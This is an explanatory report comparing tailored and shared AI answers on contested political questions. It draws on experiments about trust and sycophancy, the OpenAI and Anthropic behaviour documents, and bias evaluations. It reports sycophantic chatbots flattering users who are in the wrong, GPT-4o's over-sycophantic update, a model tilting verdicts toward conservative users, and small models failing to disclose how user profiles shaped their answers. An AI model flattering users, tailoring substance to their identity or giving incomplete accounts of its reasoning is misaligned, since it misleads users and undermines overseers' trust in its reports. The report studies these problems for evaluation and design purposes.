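Viktor will learn little from a balanced answer about the driving charge if he doesn't believe it, or if it makes him switch to an assistant that agrees with him. Supporters of tailoring therefore argue that people trust an assistant that knows them and speaks to their concerns. Supporters of shared answers reply that nobody should trust an adviser who tells each person something different. The first argument is about reported trust (how much people say they trust an answer), and the second is about deserved trust (how much they should rely on it).

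### Reported and deserved trust

An answer to a factual question deserves trust to the extent that it is likely to be correct. No one can check a verdict on a contested question, but an answer to one can still deserve more or less trust. Viktor can rely on it if its facts are accurate, it leaves out no important argument, and a green voter would have got an answer with the same substance.

People can report trusting answers more even when the answers are no more trustworthy. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including the incorrect ones. People relied less on incorrect answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies.

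A simple measure of how well people's trust follows quality is

G = T_sound − T_flawed

where T_sound is the average trust people report in sound answers and T_flawed is their average trust in flawed ones. Suppose these are 5.0 and 4.8 on a seven-point scale, so G is 0.2. A warning that lowers both by a point makes people more suspicious but leaves G at 0.2. A warning that lowers only their trust in flawed answers by a point raises G to 1.2.

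### Evidence that people like agreement

The best-known experiments concern personal conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an answer that either supported or faulted them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either supported or faulted them.

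After the live conversations, people who had talked to the supportive chatbot rated themselves 25 percent more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one, and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50 percent of the supportive chatbot group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the critical chatbot group.

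Yet participants trusted the supportive model more. They rated its competence 6 to 8 percent higher and its integrity 6 to 9 percent higher, and said they were 13 percent more likely to return to it. Many called it "objective", "fair" or "honest". In a preprint of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people who had used the critical model mentioned objectivity about equally often, so a user's description of a model as objective is weak evidence of how it behaved.

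These experiments show that people trust a chatbot that takes their side more than one that criticizes it. The experiments included no neutral chatbot, so they don't show how much people trust an answer that sets out several views.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, came closer to comparing tailored answers with shared ones. They had 200 people discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees, and an "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and disagree where appropriate. They also tested each version on standard benchmarks. This table leaves out the milder sycophantic version.

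| Version | Agrees with the user's stated view | Accurate when a user pushes for a wrong answer | Trust reported by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% | Lower than for the ordinary version |
| Ordinary | 71.7% | 59.6% | – |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% | No significant difference from the ordinary version |

Participants trusted the ordinary version more than the one that most deserved trust on matters of fact. They also found the latter less respectful and less satisfying than the other versions, although it had been instructed to stay respectful. Extra flattery did not detectably increase trust, perhaps because the ordinary version already agreed with people so often.

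Judging Viktor's arguments is different from presenting his view alongside others. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, 2026) compared chatbots that agreed with participants, opposed them or stayed balanced. Average trust was 5.49 for the balanced chatbot, 5.17 for the agreeing one and 4.56 for the opposing one. Only the opposing chatbot scored significantly lower than the others. The sample was only about 80 people, but the result suggests that people object to contradiction more than to balance. A shared answer that presents Viktor's reasons fairly may therefore reduce trust only slightly.

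However, people may prefer a sycophantic assistant to a balanced one when choosing which to keep talking to. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, had 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely to say that their chatbot understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice. In a separate experiment, 391 people rated the sycophantic chatbot higher than the neutral one for emotional support, but not significantly higher for practical advice and new perspectives. The conversations were about personal matters, where people may want more comfort than they would from an answer about a traffic charge.

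### Personalisation without agreement

If people trust tailored answers because the assistant knows them, using personal information should raise trust even when the assistant doesn't take their side. The evidence for this is weak. In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day experiment on relationship advice, participants noticed the personalisation, rating the two personalised chatbots 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations higher for how well the chatbot knew them and adapted to them. But they didn't find these chatbots more competent or useful, or their responses more appropriate.

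After the first session, participants were also less inclined to take the personalised chatbots' advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find a chatbot presumptuous if it seems to know them too soon. Part of the effect must have another cause, though, because one of the two chatbots used its memory of earlier sessions, and on the first day there were none. Both chatbots did, however, have the same instructions to personalise.

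*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports that adapting an assistant to the user's context changed participants' decisions and made them feel more influenced. The experiment detected no effect on their trust in the assistant's competence or integrity, or on their willingness to return. So stable trust ratings don't show that tailoring is harmless.

### Evidence that people notice political slant

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to compare answers from 24 models on 30 political questions, without telling them which model had written each answer. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views. On 18 of the 30 questions, participants saw almost every model's answer as left-leaning,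 according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

Democrats therefore recognised a slant in their own favour. In the experiments on attitude extremity, by contrast, people saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased. One likely reason is that Westwood's participants compared two answers side by side, whereas people in a conversation see only their own. If so, showing Viktor the answer Marta received might help him notice that his own was tailored.

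The researchers also told models to be neutral. The new answers expressed more ambivalence, and participants saw less slant in them. This change was particularly clear among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models.

This is evidence that people value balance, but it could also reflect agreement, since a neutral answer is closer than a left-leaning one to a Republican's own view. Democrats are a better test because the neutral answer is further from their view. If they also trusted it more, agreement couldn't explain the result. Trust also has to be measured separately from perceived slant, since someone may think an answer leans left and still believe it.

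A model can seem to agree with users without tailoring its answers to them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people reported more trust in answers to political questions than in answers to other questions. The researchers' reading of the conversations suggested that people had often framed their questions to fit what they already thought, and that the chatbot wasn't responding to their politics. Two users who ask leading questions in opposite directions might therefore both trust a consistent assistant for the wrong reason, because it seems to agree with them.

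### What people say they want

Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which participants, asked in general terms what they wanted from AI, mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. The same people might still give a higher rating to a chatbot that agrees with them.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey that asked people to judge specific answers rather than asking in general terms. It included over 1,000 people in 19 countries, with about a third of the participants in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of at least five prompts and explained the ranking. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on the principles of honesty and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content,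 sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

People can endorse objectivity as a principle and still disagree about which political answers are acceptable. The survey also measured what each person preferred for a single prompt. OpenAI notes that participants may not have considered wider effects, such as large-scale targeted political persuasion. Viktor might rank a conservative answer first for himself and still object to a system that gives every user their own side's answer. Nobody asked participants to choose between that system and one that gives everyone the same answer.

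Most of this evidence comes from the United States, so it is of little use for comparing countries. In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledges that no single default would satisfy people across cultural divides, but it gives no results by country. The PRISM dataset's questions about values come from a globally diverse group of people. OvertonBench, by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, takes its questions on religion, family and work from PRISM, but only Americans rated the answers. Putting those questions to raters in several countries would show whether, for example, people in some places expect firmer moral guidance.

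The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) surveyed 2,585 people in June and found that 57 percent of American voters had little or no trust in AI to give accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. Trust differed only moderately by party, at 39 percent among Republicans, 34 percent among Democrats and 28 percent among independents. The Center Square describes these people as trusting AI "a great deal", but the figures probably include milder trust, since they cover most of those who didn't express distrust.

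Many respondents may have had little relevant experience. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that only 13 percent of American adults said in February 2026 that they got news from chatbots. Republicans also trusted AI at least as much as Democrats did, although both groups had judged the models to lean left a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that perceived slant determines trust.

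### Telling people that an answer is tailored

No published experiment appears to have measured users' trust after telling them that an assistant had tailored the substance of a political answer to them, or after showing them what someone with different politics received, though a few studies come close.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner lowered their trust in the chatbot's integrity by 0.18 standard deviations and their trust in its competence by 0.11. But it didn't reliably make them less sure that they were right or more willing to repair the relationship. The results don't rule out a small benefit, of up to about 0.2 standard deviations.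 A banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect on anything measured.

Everyone in that experiment used a sycophantic chatbot, so it can't show whether the warning label improved G. The same warning might have lowered trust in a good assistant just as much. The warning also described what the chatbot might do in general. People who read "this chatbot may agree with you" can assume that this hasn't happened to them, which is harder when they can see another user's answer on the screen.

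Warnings about a chatbot's purpose may work better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested general warnings given before conversations in which a model tried to change people's views. In one study, some participants were also told the model's specific motive. People may find it easier to resist a model that is trying to persuade them than one that seems to be on their side.

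Some people notice an AI's flattery on their own. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy. About 1.3 percent of those discussions described a loss of trust, typically because the model praised everything, which made its praise meaningless. Other users liked the validation. People who post about sycophancy aren't typical users, so the percentage doesn't show how often noticing flattery damages trust.

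*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) showed people several answers to one question, but those answers differed by chance. It left opinion questions to future research, noting that users may not expect or want the same consistency on such questions.

### An experiment on disclosure

The missing experiment needs six groups. Half the participants would get tailored answers to contested questions, and the other half would get shared ones. Within each half, the researchers would tell one group nothing, give another an accurate label, and give the third both the label and the answer sent to a participant from the opposing party.

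| | Label | Second answer on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored answers | "We adapted this answer to your political views" | What the other participant read, with different substance |
| Shared answers | "Everyone who asks this gets the same substance" | What the other participant read, with the same substance |

Any label might change trust, so the effect of disclosing tailoring is

D = (T_tailored, told − T_tailored, untold) − (T_shared, told − T_shared, untold)

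where T is average reported trust. Suppose that trust in tailored answers falls from 5.3 to 4.6 when people learn about the tailoring, and trust in shared answers rises from 5.1 to 5.2. Then D = −0.7 − 0.1 = −0.8, and the tailored answers have gone from being the more trusted kind to the less trusted. If D were close to zero, supporters of tailoring could reply that people know what they are getting and don't mind.

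To measure whether trust is deserved, the researchers would remove an important argument from some of the answers in every group and compare G across the groups. People in the tailored groups might notice the omission when they saw a second answer, because the other party's version would often contain the missing argument. In the shared groups, a second copy with the same gap couldn't reveal it, so people might keep trusting answers that didn't deserve it.

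The experiment would have to be large. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 people per group to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations between two groups. D compares four groups, which doubles the variance, so detecting the same effect would take about 1,400 people per group, or 8,400 in all. At the end, the researchers could offer everyone a choice between a tailored and a shared answer to one more question. If people who had seen the other side's answer still chose the tailored one, their choice would at least be informed.

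## How developers combine a common default with user choice

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written down a compromise between shared and tailored answers, in which everyone gets a balanced answer by default but can ask for a particular side. If Marta and Viktor each ask whether the city should charge drivers, both should get the arguments for and against. If either of them asks for the traders' case, the assistant should write it. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI developers around the world have begun to publish documents describing how their models should behave, but have little independent guidance for writing them.

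### OpenAI's balanced default

OpenAI released its Model Spec in May 2024. The February 2025 update, announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, added a commitment to intellectual freedom, meaning that AI should help people explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions.

The October 2025 edition set different defaults for factual and moral questions. On factual questions, the model should follow the evidence. On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. Fundamental violations of human rights are an exception, so the model should say plainly that slavery is wrong.

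Where several views are significant, OpenAI wanted the model to give the strongest arguments for each and to divide its attention in proportion to the views' "level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidential support can conflict. In the earlier example about early Israelite religion, the view that it was polytheistic would get 180 of 200 words if the model went by academic support, 60 if it went by public acceptance, and 120 if the two counted equally. OpenAI gave no formula for combining them and didn't say whose acceptance counts. Its own sample answer on taxing the wealthy gives each side a paragraph of about the same length and includes no figures on support.

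Under a separate rule, the model should generally argue for any point on the spectrum of opinion when a user asks. OpenAI's examples include arguing for a three-storey limit on buildings and arguing against the view that taxes are bad, for a user who holds that view. If a user insists that the model pick a side, the approved reply is to flip an imaginary coin. This is consistent across users only if the coin is fair, and a single user couldn't distinguish a fair flip from one rigged to favor their own side.

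Both approved replies to "Do you believe in affirmative action?" end with a question, such as "What's your take on it?" The question keeps the conversation going, but it also invites the user to reveal their politics just before the model writes its next answer.

### What context may override

The most important rule for consistency governs how users can change a default. In the 2025 edition, only an explicit instruction could override a user-level default, but context, including background knowledge and the user's history, could override a guideline. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrode the guideline against swearing.

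Objectivity was a user-level default, which ranks above a guideline, and OpenAI promised that personalisation in ChatGPT would never override anything above the guideline level. Notes about Viktor's van and voting habits could therefore change the tone of his answer, but they couldn't replace the balanced answer with a conservative one. Together, these rules come close to prohibiting ChatGPT from tailoring its answers on contested questions to a user's identity.

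They leave a gap because memory can change an answer without overriding the default outright. Viktor's answer might include every argument but give more room to the costs for van drivers, and the model could treat that emphasis as ordinary relevance. OpenAI listed selective emphasis among the ways a model could steer people, but that rule forbids steering in pursuit of the model's own agenda. The rule against sycophancy fits this case better, because a model that tilts an answer to please Viktor is following his agenda, or what it takes his agenda to be.

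### The revision of October 2026

The 29 October 2026 edition organises the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Mowshowitz, explicit instructions can still override user-level principles, and context can still override guidelines. He also found no change to the "red-line" principles, which included the 2025 promise about personalisation. So if objectivity still has user-level authority, a saved profile still can't switch it off.

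The main addition for present purposes is a section called "Consider context carefully", which covers earlier conversations, memories, files and the results of tools. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the revision, describes its main rules:

- The model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". It should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is out of date, misread or wrong for the audience.
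- A request made once, in a particular situation, doesn't become a lasting preference unless the user says so.
- The model should distinguish what users said from what it inferred about them.
- Preferences inferred from context never outrank explicit instructions at the same or a higher level.
- When something is unclear or sensitive, the model should state its assumption or ask.

These rules would help Viktor. He asked for one letter against a cycle lane last spring, and the assistant shouldn't treat that request as a standing instruction to oppose the council. OpenAI also warns the model, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, not to treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. An assistant makes much the same mistake if it gives Viktor the conservative answer because he would probably agree with it.

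OpenAI also wants users never to have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. That is a different standard from requiring answers to be the same in substance, because Viktor might sincerely think a tilted answer is better, just as participants called sycophantic chatbots objective.

If users ask how the model used their context, it should answer fully and correctly, but it may not be able to. In the experiment on food and hobbies, small models almost never named the group they had associated with the user, even when that association influenced a story they wrote. Viktor would learn more by repeating the original question in a Temporary Chat and comparing the answers, preferably several times, since some of the difference will be due to chance.

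Mowshowitz mainly objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The two examples in KIberblick have obvious answers too. In one, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if the payee's bank details have changed. In the other, a draft message to colleagues shouldn't reveal a pregnancy that the user mentioned in private. A harder example would be a user with a long conservative history who asks, without further instructions, whether a driving charge is a good idea.

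Newsroom America reports another addition that could make consistency harder, a default on following relevant social norms. Norms on contested questions differ between communities, so a model that inferred Viktor's community might adopt that community's norms in his answer. More generally, OpenAI now wants models to use good judgement where their instructions don't address a situation. In the 2025 edition, it defended written defaults partly because a model that works everything out from broad principles is less predictable. Judgement helps in unforeseen cases but gives a model more room to treat two users differently.

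### Anthropic's constitution

In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic compares Claude to judges, mediators and civil servants, who have to serve people across political divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and generally not volunteer opinions on the most divisive political issues. It should also be able to make the strongest case for a position it doesn't hold, in terms that supporters of that position would recognise.

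Anthropic limits this reticence to questions on which informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if some users won't like it.

The two companies differ on what a model should say about its own opinions. In 2025, OpenAI approved a reply in which the model said it had no opinion on affirmative action. Anthropic lets Claude decline to share a view while acknowledging that it has one. That may be more candid, but it also gives users a reason to keep pressing. Mowshowitz contrasts the rules of action in OpenAI's document with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's. Anthropic has no formal equivalent of a default that context can't override, so more depends on how well Claude judges which details about a user are relevant.

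### Paired prompts

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude*, a test of even-handedness. In its method, called Paired Prompts, the same request is made from opposite political sides. One prompt might ask for an essay arguing that the Democratic approach to health care is better, and the other for one arguing that the Republican approach is. The test had 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task.

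Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. A pair counted as even-handed if the model engaged with both requests with similar depth and quality. The grader separately recorded whether answers acknowledged opposing arguments and whether the model refused.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
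| Llama 4 | 66% |

A model can be even-handed without balancing each answer. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing arguments in 46 percent of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 28 percent, yet their even-handedness scores differed by one point. A model passes the test if it writes equally one-sided essays for opposing positions, which is reasonable when users have asked for one side.

Small differences in the table mean little. When Anthropic had other models grade the same pairs, GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, and Opus 4.1 did so 94 percent of the time. Human graders agreed with one another only 85 percent of the time. If GPT-5's disagreements all went in one direction, they could move a model's score by 8 points, which is the gap between first place and fifth. Llama 4's score is too far below the rest for grader disagreement to explain. Newer models have since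 replaced most of those in the table.

### OpenAI's political-bias evaluation

OpenAI had published its own test a month earlier, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. It used about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic had five versions of a question, whose wording ranged from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A GPT-5 model scored the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 for five kinds of bias.

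| Kind of bias | What it might look like in an answer about the driving charge |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing Viktor's complaint as an excuse |
| User escalation | Joining in his anger at the council |
| Personal political expression | Presenting opposition to the charge as the model's own view |
| Asymmetric coverage | Giving only the case against it when he asked an open question |
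| Political refusal | Declining to discuss the charge without good reason |

The models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on charged ones. Strongly charged liberal prompts had the largest effect. OpenAI reported that GPT-5's bias scores were about 30 percent lower than those of its earlier models.

Charged wording gives the model a clue to the user's politics, so this test comes closer to testing for identity tailoring than Paired Prompts does. But the wording also changes the question. If an angry conservative question and an angry liberal one get different answers, a tester can't tell how much of the difference is due to the users' apparent politics rather than the questions themselves.

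### Mirrored requests and changed identities

A test with mirrored requests keeps the user the same and reverses the request. A test of consistency across users keeps the request the same and changes the user. Let Q(a, i) be the quality of an essay for side a when the user has identity i. Paired Prompts checks whether

Q(for, none) ≈ Q(against, none)

where "none" means that the model has no information about the user. Consistency requires instead that, for each side a and any two identities i and i′,

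Q(a, i) ≈ Q(a, i′)

Here is an imaginary assistant that passes the first test and fails the second, with quality scored out of 10.

| What the assistant knows | Essay for the charge | Essay against the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 8 | 8 |
| Marta's history | 9 | 6 |
| Viktor's history | 6 | 9 |

A developer who tested only the first row would find perfect balance. Averaging results from real accounts wouldn't help, because both essays would average 7.5 across Marta and Viktor. An assistant could also be consistent across users but plainly biased, for example if everyone who asked got an essay scoring 9 for the charge and one scoring 5 against it.

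A developer could easily combine the tests by running Anthropic's 1,350 pairs with no profile, a left-wing profile and a right-wing profile, then comparing the answers across profiles as well as within each pair. This would produce 8,100 answers, and adding one open question per topic would produce another 450. The open questions matter because an assistant could write equally good essays for every user on request and still favor one side when Viktor simply asks about the charge.

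OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ChatGPT responded differently to the same request when the user's name was associated with a different gender or race. It found no difference in overall quality, and fewer than 1 percent of the differences linked to names reflected a harmful stereotype. The same design would work with political profiles or saved memories in place of names. For now, the Princeton audit provides evidence of that kind from outside the company, and it found a small tilt that a mirrored test on blank accounts would have missed.

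### Whether models follow the rules

These documents describe how developers intend their models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges in both the old and new editions that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025) points to significant gaps between developers' promises and their models' behaviour, such as the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.8 also departed from Anthropic's default in the audit with scripted users, where it gave verdicts mainly to strongly conservative users.

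In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how closely OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec as a whole. They wrote 596 short test conversations covering 225 of its clauses, each with a note on what compliance would mean. GPT-5 Thinking graded every response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a response passed if its median score was at least 6.

| Model | Responses that complied |
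|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The model that did the grading received the highest score. Human-checked notes limit favouritism but may not remove it. Part of the improvement over GPT-4o reflects changes to the rules after OpenAI trained that model. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the test doesn't weight clauses by importance or by how often they matter in real use.

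The test is also too coarse to show whether a model follows any one rule. It has fewer than three conversations per clause on average, and a model that broke a clause a fifth of the time would still have a 51 percent chance (0.8³) of passing three out of three. The test uses simple, everyday conversations and has yet to add longer and adversarial ones. Guo and Wolfe published the results in March 2026, seven months before OpenAI added the section on context and memories, so the scores don't measure how well models follow that section.

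OpenAI also changes its models and its rules separately. Its *Model Release Notes* report that in August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which could affect answers to the leading questions that chatbot users tend to ask. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records that on the day of the October revision, OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on free and low-cost plans, but left the main GPT-6 model on its Plus and Pro plans unchanged. If Marta has a free account and Viktor pays for Plus, the same rules apply to both, but they may be talking to differently tuned versions of the model.
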